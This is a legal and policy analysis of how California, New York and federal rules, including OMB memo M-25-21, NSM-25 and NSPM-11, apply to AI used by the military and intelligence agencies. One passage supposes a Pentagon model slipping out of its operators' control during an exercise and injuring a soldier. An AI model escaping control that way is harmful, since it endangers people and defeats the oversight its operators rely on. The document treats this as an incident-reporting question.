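SB 53 still covers a model version fine-tuned for the Pentagon, because its computing threshold counts the original training run as well as later modifications. Supplying that version to the Pentagon is deployment, which the law defines as making a model available to a third party for use. The law makes an exception when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so the company could lend the version to a military laboratory for testing without publishing anything.

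The company largely decides whether the version is "substantially modified". SB 53 does not define the phrase but requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it decides. A company that expects military work could count only major changes as substantial, but it would have to publish that standard and apply it to its commercial releases too.

If the version needs a transparency report, the company can redact whatever national security requires. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. Redaction will often let the company comply with both the contract and state law, in which case there is no strict conflict and section 5(d) does not apply. If the contract forbids the company to acknowledge that the version exists, the duty to publish no longer applies.

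A company's power to redact covers only the documents it publishes, so it does not extend to incident reports. If the Pentagon version of a model slipped out of its operators' control during an exercise and a drone injured a soldier, the company would have to report the accident to California unless a term of its contract forbade it. The exclusion for lawful federal activity would not remove this duty, because SB 53 makes a loss of control that causes injury reportable whether or not it involves a catastrophic risk.

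From January 2027, the company may also have to report the accident to New York within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days, if the model operates even partly in New York. New York's law has no equivalent of California's contract clause. If the details are classified, federal secrecy law would override the state duty anyway. The clause makes the most difference when the details are unclassified and only the contract makes them confidential. Without it, the company might have to choose between breaching the contract and risking a state penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

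### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

Federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, would remove these duties for every developer, regardless of its customers. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The governor of Texas mentioned the moratorium in his signing message for House Bill 149 and said it was unclear what federal law would finally provide (Office of the Texas Governor). Congress did not adopt the moratorium (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). Late that year, Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 but gave up.

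President Trump then turned to the courts with Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, which targets state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A legal commentary on Mondaq set out arguments the government might use, including that disclosure duties like those in the RAISE Act compel speech in breach of the First Amendment and that a patchwork of state rules burdens interstate commerce. Neither argument depends on national security, and both would help a company with no military customers just as much.

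The order contains no clause on defence work. It directs the president's advisers to draft a statute preempting state AI laws, but to exempt laws on certain subjects, including child safety and the states' own use of AI. Military contracts are not on that list, so a state law that burdened them would get no special protection.

The administration has had some success in Colorado, although the state's own legislators rewrote the law. The Justice Department challenged a diversity provision in the 2024 act, and the legislature left it out of the replacement, as Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reported.

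In March 2026 the White House published a framework for federal AI legislation. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on a later memorandum lists the framework's topics as children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce. Defence is not listed, though the framework's text could still contain a clause on it. In Congress, neither the three-year suspension of state AI laws in the Obernolte–Trahan draft nor the bill under negotiation in the Senate has a publicly known defence clause.

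Congress could also use the next NDAA to preempt state AI laws. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the committee drafts for fiscal year 2027 deal with autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' capabilities. Its summary does not mention preemption. As of early December 2026, Congress has not displaced any of the four state laws.

A moratorium on state AI laws that added no federal duties would hardly need a defence exemption, since contractors would have no state AI duties to be exempted from. But the Senate negotiators have discussed putting federal duties on AI companies, and in writing such a law Congress would have to decide whether those duties apply to models that companies build for the Pentagon.

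## How federal AI rules leave out national security systems

Federal agencies must follow rules when they use AI, although Congress has passed no general law for the companies that develop it. Since 2020 these rules have come from Congress, Presidents Trump and Biden, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management. Most of the rules exclude "national security systems", a category Congress created for computer purchasing and security. This exclusion is the closest thing in federal law to a standing exemption for military AI.

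### What counts as a national security system

The definition is in section 3552(b)(6) of title 44 of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in 2014 as part of a law on federal information security. It covers any information system, including a telecommunications system, that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organisation uses or operates on its behalf. The system qualifies if its function, operation or use does any of the following:

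- involves intelligence activities, as a database of intercepted phone calls would
- involves cryptologic activities related to national security, which means making and breaking codes
- involves command and control of military forces, like the software that carries a general's orders to brigades
- involves equipment that is "an integral part of a weapon or weapons system", such as a missile's guidance computer
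- is "critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions"

A system also qualifies, whatever it does, if the government protects it at all times under the procedures for classified information.

The definition excludes routine administrative and business applications, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management, but only from the test for mission-critical systems. A payroll program on an ordinary office network is not a national security system, but it would become one if the Army moved it to a network that is always protected as classified.

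The Army convoy-planning software in the earlier example is harder to classify. Logistics is on the list of routine applications, so a program that schedules furniture deliveries to a base in Kansas is not a national security system. If commanders use the program to route trucks through a combat zone, it arguably involves command and control, in which case the exception for routine applications doesn't apply.

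Whether a system counts as a national security system does not depend on who owns it. The State Department's classified message network counts even though the department is a civilian agency, while the Army's public recruitment website does not.

Congress wrote an early version of the list in 1981 to free some military computers from the purchasing rules that applied to civilian ones. According to the history notes in the U.S. Code (2011), the Pentagon's procurement law had nearly the same list, with the same exception for routine business, until Congress rewrote the section in 2006. The drafters were thinking of mainframes and had no reason to consider a general-purpose program that could both do the payroll and plan an air strike.

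### Who makes the rules for these systems

Under Title 44, OMB normally sets information-security policy for federal agencies and the Department of Homeland Security administers it. Section 3553(d) removes most of that authority for national security systems. OMB still oversees agencies' compliance with the statute and reports to Congress each year. Under section 3557, the head of each agency that operates a national security system must protect it in proportion to the harm a breach would cause. The agency head must also follow the standards written for such systems "as directed by the President".

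Section 3553(e) covers defence and intelligence systems that need not meet the definition above but hold information whose loss or disruption would have a "debilitating impact" on the mission. An unclassified database of spare parts for fighter aircraft might be one. OMB must delegate its main policy-making powers over these systems to the secretary of defense or the director of national intelligence.

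The Committee on National Security Systems issues most of the detailed standards for national security systems. President Trump re-established it on 12 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which also rescinded the 1990 directive that had governed this field. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs the committee. Its members are the secretary of defense, the director of national intelligence, the director of OMB and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), each acting through a deputy or a chief information officer.

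Every agency that owns or operates a national security system must follow the committee's directives. The systems must at least meet the security standards that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes for civilian agencies, unless the committee decides otherwise. The NSA's director, as "National Manager", can issue emergency directives when a threat appears, and OMB checks whether civilian agencies comply.

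All of this concerns cybersecurity. NSPM-12 mentions AI only when it cites the title of NSPM-11, which Trump had signed a week earlier. The committee's authority over how AI behaves comes from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the committee and OMB until 3 September 2026 to issue a policy on AI in national security systems. No such policy is publicly known, though the committee may have issued one.

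### The scope clauses since 2020

GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents to identify what federal agencies must do about AI. Six instruments matter most for the military, and the table quotes the clause that sets the scope of each.

| Instrument | Scope clause | Is the Department of Defense left out? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13960 (December 2020) | "excludes the Department of Defense" | Wholly | In force |
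| AI in Government Act (December 2020) | "agency" has "the meaning given the term in section 3502" | No | In force, uncodified |
| Advancing American AI Act (December 2022) | "Nothing in this section shall apply to the Department of Defense" | Partly: from lists of AI uses | In force, uncodified; the duty to keep lists lasts five years |
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Coordination of AI "other than the use of AI in national security systems" | Partly | Revoked January 2025 |
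| OMB memo M-24-10 (March 2024) | Does not cover AI "used as a component of a National Security System" | Partly: also from lists of individual AI uses | Replaced April 2025 |
| OMB memo M-25-21 (April 2025) | The same words | Partly: also from lists of AI uses | In force |

Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2020), which Trump issued in his first term, has the broadest exclusion. It set principles for agencies' use of AI, including accuracy, traceability and regular monitoring. It excluded the whole Department of Defense and agencies that work wholly in intelligence. For all other agencies, it excluded AI used in defence or national security systems, as defined in title 44 of the U.S. Code "or as determined by the agency". A civilian department could therefore treat a system as a defence system even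 if it did not meet the statutory definition. Under the order, agencies had to follow other guidelines for such systems, such as the ethical principles that the Pentagon had adopted that February.

Congress passed the AI in Government Act later the same month. It required OMB to send guidance on AI to the head of each agency, and required each agency to publish a plan for following it. The act borrows its definition of "agency" from title 44, which expressly includes the military departments, and it has no exclusion for defence or for national security systems. OMB later left those systems out of its guidance, although the act did not instruct it to do so.

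The borrowed definition leaves out facilities that the government owns and contractors operate, including national defence research laboratories such as Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons. OMB's memos use the same definition, but they also cover AI that someone else develops or uses on an agency's behalf.

The Advancing American AI Act, which Congress attached to the NDAA for fiscal year 2023, requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses and publish them where they can. Its text appears in the notes to title 40 of the U.S. Code. One clause exempts the Department of Defense from only the section on inventories. Another exempts every element of the intelligence community from the whole act, including the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which are both part of the Department of Defense.

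The rest of the department remains subject to the act's other provisions. One of them requires OMB to ensure that AI contracts protect privacy and secure training data against tampering. But OMB's procurement memo, M-25-22, exempts AI that an agency buys as a component of a national security system, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. The clause on contracts contains no such exemption, so OMB must have added it.

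President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set mandatory practices for agencies' use of AI, but left national security systems to a separate memorandum. OMB then issued M-24-10, which excused the Department of Defense from listing its AI uses individually. The department still had to publish totals for uses outside national security systems, including how many affected people's rights or safety. M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10 in April 2025, does not require these totals.

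### What the exclusion removes

The main rule that excludes national security systems is M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). In this memo, Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told agencies to adopt AI faster but to take minimum precautions with "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects matters such as civil rights, access to government services, health, safety or critical infrastructure, even if there is a human in the loop.

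Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs wants an AI system to flag disability claims as fraudulent. OMB presumes that detecting benefit fraud is high-impact, so the department has to do seven things:

1. Test the system before using it, in a way that reflects real conditions.
2. Write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, the quality of its data and its likely effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer inside the department who did not help develop the system must examine the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk.
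3. Monitor the system for harm after it goes into use.
4. Train the staff who act on its output.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give veterans whose claims it affects a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Offer users and the public a way to comment, again where appropriate.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were doing this. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI. Small pilot projects are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them.

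The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that complying would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency then publishes a summary, as far as the law allows.

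An official who correctly identifies a system as a national security system needs no waiver, because none of the seven practices in M-25-21 applies to it. The memo does not require the official to make a finding or report the decision. An official can therefore face more paperwork for skipping one test on a benefits system than for treating a targeting system as outside the memo.

The memo still requires the department to appoint a chief AI officer, run a governance board and publish a compliance plan. The department must also apply the seven practices to its ordinary business systems when the use is high-impact. It does not have to publish an inventory or list its main AI uses in its public AI strategy. Vought excused intelligence agencies from the seven practices for all their systems but encouraged them to follow the practices.

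### One model, three uses

Suppose an air base licenses one language model. The finance office uses it to decide which civilian mechanics qualify for hazard pay, an intelligence squadron uses it to summarise reports on enemy air defences, and operations planners use it to propose targets.

| Use | National security system? | OMB's seven practices | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard pay, on an unclassified network | No | Apply | Federal employment, privacy and information-security law |
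| Intelligence summaries | Yes: intelligence activities | Do not apply | Committee directives on security; intelligence and Pentagon policies |
| Proposed targets | Yes: command and control | Do not apply | Committee directives on security; Pentagon policies; the law of war |

Pay decisions for federal employees are on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses. The base therefore has to test the model for this job, and a mechanic who loses hazard pay should be able to get a human review. If the model only adds up hours for a clerk who makes the decision, an official could conclude that the use is not high-impact, but would have to send the reasons in writing to the chief AI officer.

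The seven practices do not apply to the intelligence squadron's use for two reasons, each sufficient on its own. The system involves intelligence activities, and the Air Force's intelligence elements belong to the intelligence community.

OMB's list also includes the use of "kinetic or non-kinetic measures for attack" that could seriously injure people. Software that proposes targets to a military commander is almost certainly part of a national security system, so OMB's presumption about attacks does not apply to the planners' use of the model, even though the wording seems to cover it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons might apply instead, depending on whether the model is part of a weapon system.

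All three offices use the same model, but M-25-21 treats them differently because the model is part of different systems. If the base moved everything onto one permanently classified network to save money, the hazard-pay tool would probably become part of a national security system, even though the model would still do the same thing. The mechanics would then lose the human review that OMB's rules provide, quite possibly without anyone intending it.

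The department itself would decide how to classify each system. No statute names an official for the task. Section 3557 makes each agency head responsible for the national security systems the agency operates, and guidance NIST issued in 2003 leaves each agency to identify its own. At the air base, someone in the department's information-technology offices would probably make the decision.

NSPM-12 adds a modest check by requiring every agency to keep an inventory of its national security systems, update it each year and make it available to the NSA's director. The memorandum does not require agencies to publish the inventories. It also told the committee to set up a working group by 11 August 2026 to determine which civilian agency systems belong in the category. If an air base mislabeled a system, the department's own staff, its inspector general or a congressional committee would have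 to catch the error.

Officials could also confuse two definitions of a national security system. M-25-21 uses only the definition in section 3552, while NSPM-12 adds the mission-critical defence and intelligence systems in section 3553(e), as Biden's 2021 cybersecurity order did. If a breach of the hazard-pay system would debilitate the department's mission, the system could therefore be a national security system under NSPM-12 but an ordinary one under M-25-21. An official who found it in the NSPM-12 inventory might wrongly assume that OMB's AI rules did not apply to it.

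### A codified exemption or a different rule-maker

One could call this, in effect, a codified exemption, since the definition is in the U.S. Code and OMB used the same exclusion under Biden and Trump, who agreed on little else about AI. The planners at the air base need not carry out any of OMB's seven practices. Some critics go further and argue that national-security AI has lost its safeguards. The title of a 2026 piece by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, suggests this view: *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*.

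Congress has codified an exemption for national security systems, but from a different set of rules. Section 11103 of title 40 of the U.S. Code, *Applicability to national security systems* (2023), exempts these systems, with some exceptions, from chapter 113 of that title, which covers how agencies buy and manage information technology. The Code's editors print both AI acts as notes in chapter 113, but the notes are separate laws, so the exemption almost certainly does not cover them.

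If OMB deleted the exclusion from M-25-21, the Advancing American AI Act would still keep the targeting tool off the public inventory and exempt the intelligence squadron from the act's requirements. Section 3553(d) would still prevent OMB from using its information-security powers over either system. But none of these provisions clearly bars OMB from requiring the Air Force to test a targeting model before using it.

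The Pentagon could object that the AI in Government Act only lets OMB "inform" agencies' policies and "recommend" approaches, not impose conditions on military operations. The objection would be fair, but it would also weaken the case for the practices M-25-21 requires of civilian agencies. In any case, OMB works for the president, so the change would happen only if he wanted it.

Congress has codified only the definition of a national security system. It has also enacted two narrower exclusions, for defence inventories and for intelligence agencies, which are binding though uncodified. The broad exclusion from the seven practices is a sentence in OMB memo M-25-21, which an OMB director can rewrite. Because the memo never covered these systems, they are outside its scope rather than exempt from it.

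The other interpretation is that the government has merely made a different rule-maker responsible for these systems. A footnote in Vought's memo supports this. It calls for appropriate management of AI risk in national security systems but says they "are governed through other policy", citing the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy, its directive on autonomous weapons and the intelligence community's ethical principles. NSPM-11 also calls for the new policy to be as consistent with M-25-21 as is appropriate, which suggests that the president wanted some rules for military AI.

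This interpretation is right about information security, where the rule-makers have clear powers and agencies must obey them, but it is much weaker for AI. Title 44 defines information security as protecting the integrity, confidentiality and availability of information. A targeting model could meet all three requirements and still mistake a school for a barracks. The policies in Vought's footnote cover such mistakes, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies wrote them for themselves and can withdraw them. The argument depends on the policy that was due in September 2026 to provide binding AI rules from outside those agencies.

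The exclusion in M-25-21 has only one of the five features of a full exemption, a rule that would otherwise apply. Congress has required more in cybersecurity. Under a law it passed in 2022 and amended in 2023, the head of an intelligence agency may exempt a national security system from cybersecurity requirements by following procedures that the NSA's director sets. The congressional intelligence committees receive an annual report that lists every exemption and the reasons for it. Congress has not required a similar report on AI, so its members may have to ask the Pentagon which of its systems are outside OMB's rules.

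## The presidential memoranda of 2024 and 2026 on national-security AI

In October 2024, President Biden issued government-wide rules for the systems that OMB had left out of its AI rules. He did so through a memorandum known as NSM-25 and a companion framework, which listed things that military and intelligence agencies must not do with AI. President Trump rescinded these rules on 5 June 2026 by signing NSPM-11, which prioritizes faster adoption and leaves most of the detailed rules for officials to write later.

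### NSM-25 and its framework

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set three aims: to lead the world in developing safe AI, use powerful AI for national security, and build international rules for AI. Its risk rules covered every intelligence agency, and any other agency when it used AI as part of a national security system. They did not cover the Executive Office of the President.

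Most of the detail is in the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. Biden required officials to make this document public and to keep it as close as possible to M-24-10, OMB's AI memo at the time. Every federal use of AI was meant to fall under one document or the other, except for a few activities such as basic research.

The framework prohibited nine uses of AI. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer someone's religion or race from biometric data alone. They also had to keep a human involved in every step critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

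Some of the nine prohibitions were weaker than they look. The ban on unlawfully suppressing free speech added little to existing law. The ban on using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike did not apply if the agency had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. The nuclear ban, however, had no exceptions.

A second list covered "high-impact" uses, which agencies could pursue with extra safeguards. AI was high-impact if its output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to matters such as national security, civil rights or safety. The framework presumed that seven kinds of activity met this definition. They included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, and labelling someone a suspected terrorist when the label could affect their liberty or immigration status. Another was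 running malicious software that uses AI to rewrite its own code without human oversight, in a way that risks the software spreading by itself. The framework left autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's own directive.

Using a model to pick out possible terrorists among visa applicants counted as a high-impact use, so an intelligence agency that wanted to do this had to follow twelve minimum practices. It had to write an assessment showing that the model was likely to help and better suited to the job than the alternatives. It had to test the model in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone who had not helped develop the model evaluate it. It also had to look for unlawful bias, for instance by checking whether the model made more mistakes about some ethnic groups than others. The remaining practices included training operators, keeping them from trusting the model too much,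 and giving staff a way to report misuse.

Agencies had 180 days to start following these practices. That period ended in late April 2025, three months after Biden left office, so the Trump administration was responsible for putting most of the framework into effect.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the practices for a particular AI application after consulting officials such as the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers. The chief AI officer had to find in writing that the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. Waivers lasted up to a year and could be renewed. The officer had to report each waiver to the president's national security adviser within three days, and the department had to publish its total number of waivers each year. The officer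 could not waive the bans on the nine prohibited uses.

This waiver procedure had all five features of a full exemption in U.S. environmental law: a rule, a named decision-maker, a required finding, a time limit and a report. Privacy officers had to include the waivers in reports that an existing statute requires them to send to Congress. But the framework had no statute of its own, so a later president could simply remove it.

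### The four pillars of NSPM-11

NSPM-11 is six pages long, while NSM-25 and its framework together run to more than thirty. In it the White House sets out four "pillars" for what it calls the national security enterprise, meaning the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role:

- Adoption: agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and get the most advanced commercial models to their staff without delay.
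- Adaptation: they should start from commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build their own only where security or the mission requires it.
- Assurance: they must make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and test it.
- Accountability: they may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and commanders and agency heads answer for this.

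Two of the terms under assurance come from AI safety research. Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives. For example, a model is steerable if an Army unit has trained it to follow the unit's reporting rules and it keeps following them when a user asks it not to. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's actions and their results, and to correct it when necessary. A model might be controllable without being very steerable if its operators could always see and stop a mistake but could not shape its behaviour well. Neither definition includes a test or a minimum score, so agencies must decide how much steerability is enough.

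The accountability pillar replaces nine prohibitions with three broader, vaguer ones. Trump did not define censorship or ideological bias. The bar on unlawful surveillance covers only surveillance that the law or an agency's own authorisation rules already forbid, so an agency whose lawyers have approved a surveillance programme can continue it.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) ranks these three prohibitions among the clearest civil-liberties commitments in any American AI policy document. That seems generous, since the 2024 list was much more specific. The article also identifies the main weakness of the three prohibitions: no oversight body or reporting requirement exists to enforce them, and the burden falls on commanders and agency heads.

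Under NSPM-11, the agency with the visa model would still have to test it, and its director would be accountable if the model broke the law. But the memorandum does not require a written assessment, an evaluation by someone outside the development team, or a check for errors across ethnic groups. The agency might do these things anyway under its own policies.

An applicant whom the model wrongly flagged could not sue under either memorandum. Section 7(c) of NSPM-11 is the standard clause ruling out enforceable rights, and Biden put the same clause in NSM-25 and its framework. The applicant would need a claim under the Constitution or a statute, if one were available. The repeal therefore removed duties officials owed to their superiors and some public reporting, but no rights that a court would have upheld.

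### Control over the vendor's switch

The most novel part of NSPM-11 concerns the companies that supply AI models. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, unless the government knows and approves. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use prompted this requirement, according to several experts in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*.

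The wording is ambiguous because the condition about government approval directly follows "materially modify" and might apply only to modification. In that case, a company would be barred from having the ability to disable a system even with approval. The White House fact sheet also applies the condition to disabling and degrading, which is the more natural policy.

The clause poses a bigger difficulty because it forbids a company from being able to switch a model off, not just from doing so. A company that runs a model on its own servers always has that ability, whatever it has promised, and a contract clause alone would only give the government a claim for damages after the shutdown. An agency that took the clause literally would need a copy of the model on computers that the government controls, and would have to block the company's remote access to it.

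It is also unclear how the clause applies to refusals. Developers train commercial models to decline some requests, such as those for instructions on making a nerve agent. If a model declines to help a military chemist who has a legitimate reason to ask, the company has arguably prevented a use of the system. But the company trained the model to refuse before the government bought it, and the government may have known about that training. The memorandum does not address this case, so the contract would have to address it.

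There is a good military reason for the clause. A commander must not lose a planning tool halfway through an operation because the supplier objects to the operation or has a billing dispute. But the company, which often understands its model best, can no longer act alone. If its engineers discovered that an update had made the model misreport the positions of friendly troops, they would have to persuade an official before withdrawing the update, and the official might be reluctant to lose the tool. NSPM-11 leaves such corrections to the government, so they work only if the agency has staff who can recognise the fault.

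### Ending contracts

Trump's memorandum requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2, which contains the four pillars. This requirement also covers subcontractors. Small Wars Journal lists it among the tasks due within 90 days, but the memorandum sets no deadline for it.

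The government can terminate a contract for default or for convenience. Termination for default means that the company failed to perform, and the company may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. Termination for convenience requires no fault, and the government normally pays for work already done. NSPM-11 allows either, but it cannot turn lawful conduct under an existing contract into a default. A company that sold a model with agreed limits on its use does not default by holding the government to those limits, though the government could still end the contract for convenience.

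Section 2 does not make clear which conduct puts a company at risk, because nearly all its duties fall on agencies. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets the memorandum as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Trump probably intended that. But the section also mentions ideological bias, so an agency head could perhaps act against a company whose models repeatedly gave answers that officials considered slanted. The memorandum does not specify how many incidents make a pattern, and it provides no hearing. The company could challenge a termination under the contract, usually before a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims.

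Agency heads may set up a waiver process for companies they cannot do without. Each waiver can last up to a year and must be necessary for national security, for reasons such as an operational imperative or the sharing of threat intelligence. The agency head must personally report each waiver in writing, within 30 days, to the president's advisers on science and national security. When Trump signed the memorandum, those advisers were Michael Kratsios and Marco Rubio, who was also secretary of state, as Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes. Trump did not require agencies to report waivers to Congress or publish the total number.

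Both presidents used one-year waivers. Under Biden's framework, an official needed a waiver to use AI without one of the safeguards, whereas NSPM-11 requires one to keep buying from a company that the order would otherwise cut off.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that a policy memorandum would not be enough and that the administration would have to put its demands into individual contracts. She was waiting to see how the termination power would be worded as a contract clause. Crowell & Moring also expected the four pillars to become contract requirements.

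### What was due in September and October 2026

NSPM-11 set deadlines of 90 or 120 days for most of its tasks. The table lists the four tasks that matter most for how agencies govern AI.

| Product | Responsible | Due | Public status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and OMB | 3 September | No published text and no report that it exists |
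| Classified annex | Not named | 3 September | No public confirmation that it exists |
| Joint strategy for AI risk management | Director of national intelligence, secretary of defense and NSA director | 3 October | Unclear; White House officials review it before publication |
| Standard methods for testing AI | Secretary of defense, through the NSA director, and director of national intelligence | 3 October | Unclear; White House officials review them, and publication is only "where appropriate" |

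The first of these was supposed to replace Biden's framework. Trump asked for it to include implementation and reporting requirements and to follow M-25-21, OMB's current AI memo, as far as appropriate. If the committee and OMB have not issued it, national security systems have apparently had no government-wide AI rules since 5 June except the four pillars.

The new policy may have been issued without public notice. Biden ordered that his framework "shall be made public", but Trump set no such requirement for its replacement. Biden also listed what his framework and any successor must contain, including prohibited uses, minimum practices and whistleblower protections. That list lapsed with NSM-25, so the committee could comply with NSPM-11 by writing a policy with no prohibitions.

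The lack of a public record is even less informative about the annex. NSM-25 also had a classified annex, which the public knew about only because Biden mentioned it in the memorandum.

Officials had to finish their work and send it to the White House by the two October deadlines. Publication could come months later, and the testing methods might never be published. The risk strategy may also be narrower than its name suggests. Its stated purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of critical AI systems, the same three goals as in federal information security, so it might not cover whether a model gives accurate or lawful advice.

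Other tasks had the same deadlines. By 3 September, officials had to produce a plan for secure computing facilities, including a test range for AI, and the Pentagon had to revise its directive on autonomous weapons. By 3 October, the national security agencies had to speed up how they buy models, and personnel officials had to start work on a reserve of outside AI experts for the government to call on.

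### The arguments over the change

To justify rescinding NSM-25, Trump blamed earlier administrations in NSPM-11 for bureaucracy that slowed AI adoption and for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". The White House added in its fact sheet that NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates", presumably a reference to its provisions on discrimination and bias.

The complaint about delay is plausible, because the twelve practices take time and an agency that wants to try a new model every few months would have to keep reassessing its high-impact uses. But neither document names a system that the framework delayed. Biden had also told agencies to speed up their approval of AI for national security systems.

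The complaint about single vendors does not match the text of NSM-25, which called for simpler purchasing to give the government access to a wide range of AI systems. The government may still have depended on one vendor, since Anthropic's Claude was, according to Breaking Defense, the first commercial language model authorised for classified networks. But by the administration's own account, the Pentagon reached agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks in May 2026, while NSM-25 was still in force, so the rules evidently did not prevent it from finding other suppliers.

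Four days after Trump signed the memorandum, the privacy group EPIC objected that he had removed the list of prohibited uses, the high-impact category and the minimum practices without a substitute. That description is accurate, except that the memorandum does include three general prohibitions. The administration could answer that the substitute was due in September, but agencies had nothing equivalent to follow in the meantime.

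EPIC also objected to NSPM-11's reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections extend to many noncitizens in the United States. The memorandum cannot take those protections away, and Trump ordered agencies to carry it out consistently with the law. But an analyst who reads only the memorandum might conclude that a permanent resident's data needs less care.

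Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, welcomed the memorandum. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, praising the focus on technical talent, secure computing, testing and updated guidance for autonomous weapons. Carson's statement does not mention the rescinded prohibitions, so he and EPIC were judging different parts of the document and their views are compatible.

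*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies as a Pentagon official, found more continuity than change, since both presidents made human commanders responsible for how AI is used. His view carries some weight because he had a stake in the old rules. But it applies much less to the procedures than to the principles, because NSPM-11 itself keeps almost none of the steps that the framework required before an agency used a high-impact system. Horowitz's main worry was whether anyone would trust this administration to carry out its commitments.

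Biden's NSM-25 gave the AI Safety Institute at NIST, the civilian standards body, the job of testing frontier models for dangers to the public, but left each agency to evaluate the systems it meant to use for national security. Trump's NSPM-11 gives NIST no role. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, described a shift from voluntary tests by NIST under Biden to testing inside the security agencies under Trump. This somewhat overstates the change, since NSM-25 had already left agencies to evaluate their own systems.

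### How long a memorandum lasts

Biden tried to make NSM-25 last. He ordered several departments to report on their progress every year for at least five years, and the framework required a meeting of the National Security Council's Deputies Committee, a group of senior officials from the main security departments, for any update. None of this bound Trump, who could end the memorandum without a vote in Congress, a notice period or a finding that the old rules had failed. He did so with one sentence, which "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance".

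The sentence does not name the framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it. It is less clear whether the phrase also covers the guidance that NSM-25 required each department to write for its own staff. A department might reasonably have kept its guidance until the new policy arrived, since Trump told agencies to revise their policies only after that.

This repealed the framework rather than exempting agencies from it. Agencies no longer need waivers, so there are none for anyone to count or question.

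The next president could rescind NSPM-11 just as easily, on the first day in office, but its effect on contracts may last longer. If the Pentagon signs a five-year agreement under which a company gives up the ability to disable its model, that term will bind the company until the agreement ends or the parties change it, whoever is president. The bans on censorship and surveillance could end with the memorandum unless they are also written into contracts or statutes. Nguyen urged Congress to put the memorandum's main elements, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, into defence and intelligence legislation (Nguyen and Horowitz).

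### AGI-class systems in the two memoranda

Neither president set rules specifically for AGI-class systems, though Biden came closer in NSM-25. He observed that AI might continue to become more powerful and general-purpose, and he defined a "frontier AI model" as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance. Because the cutting edge moves, this definition would have covered an AGI-class system whenever one appeared. Biden also asked the AI Safety Institute to test at least two frontier models for the ability to carry out malicious behaviour autonomously or to automate the development of other dangerous models. But the tests depended on the developers' cooperation, and a worrying result would have led to a report and advice, not a ban on using the model.

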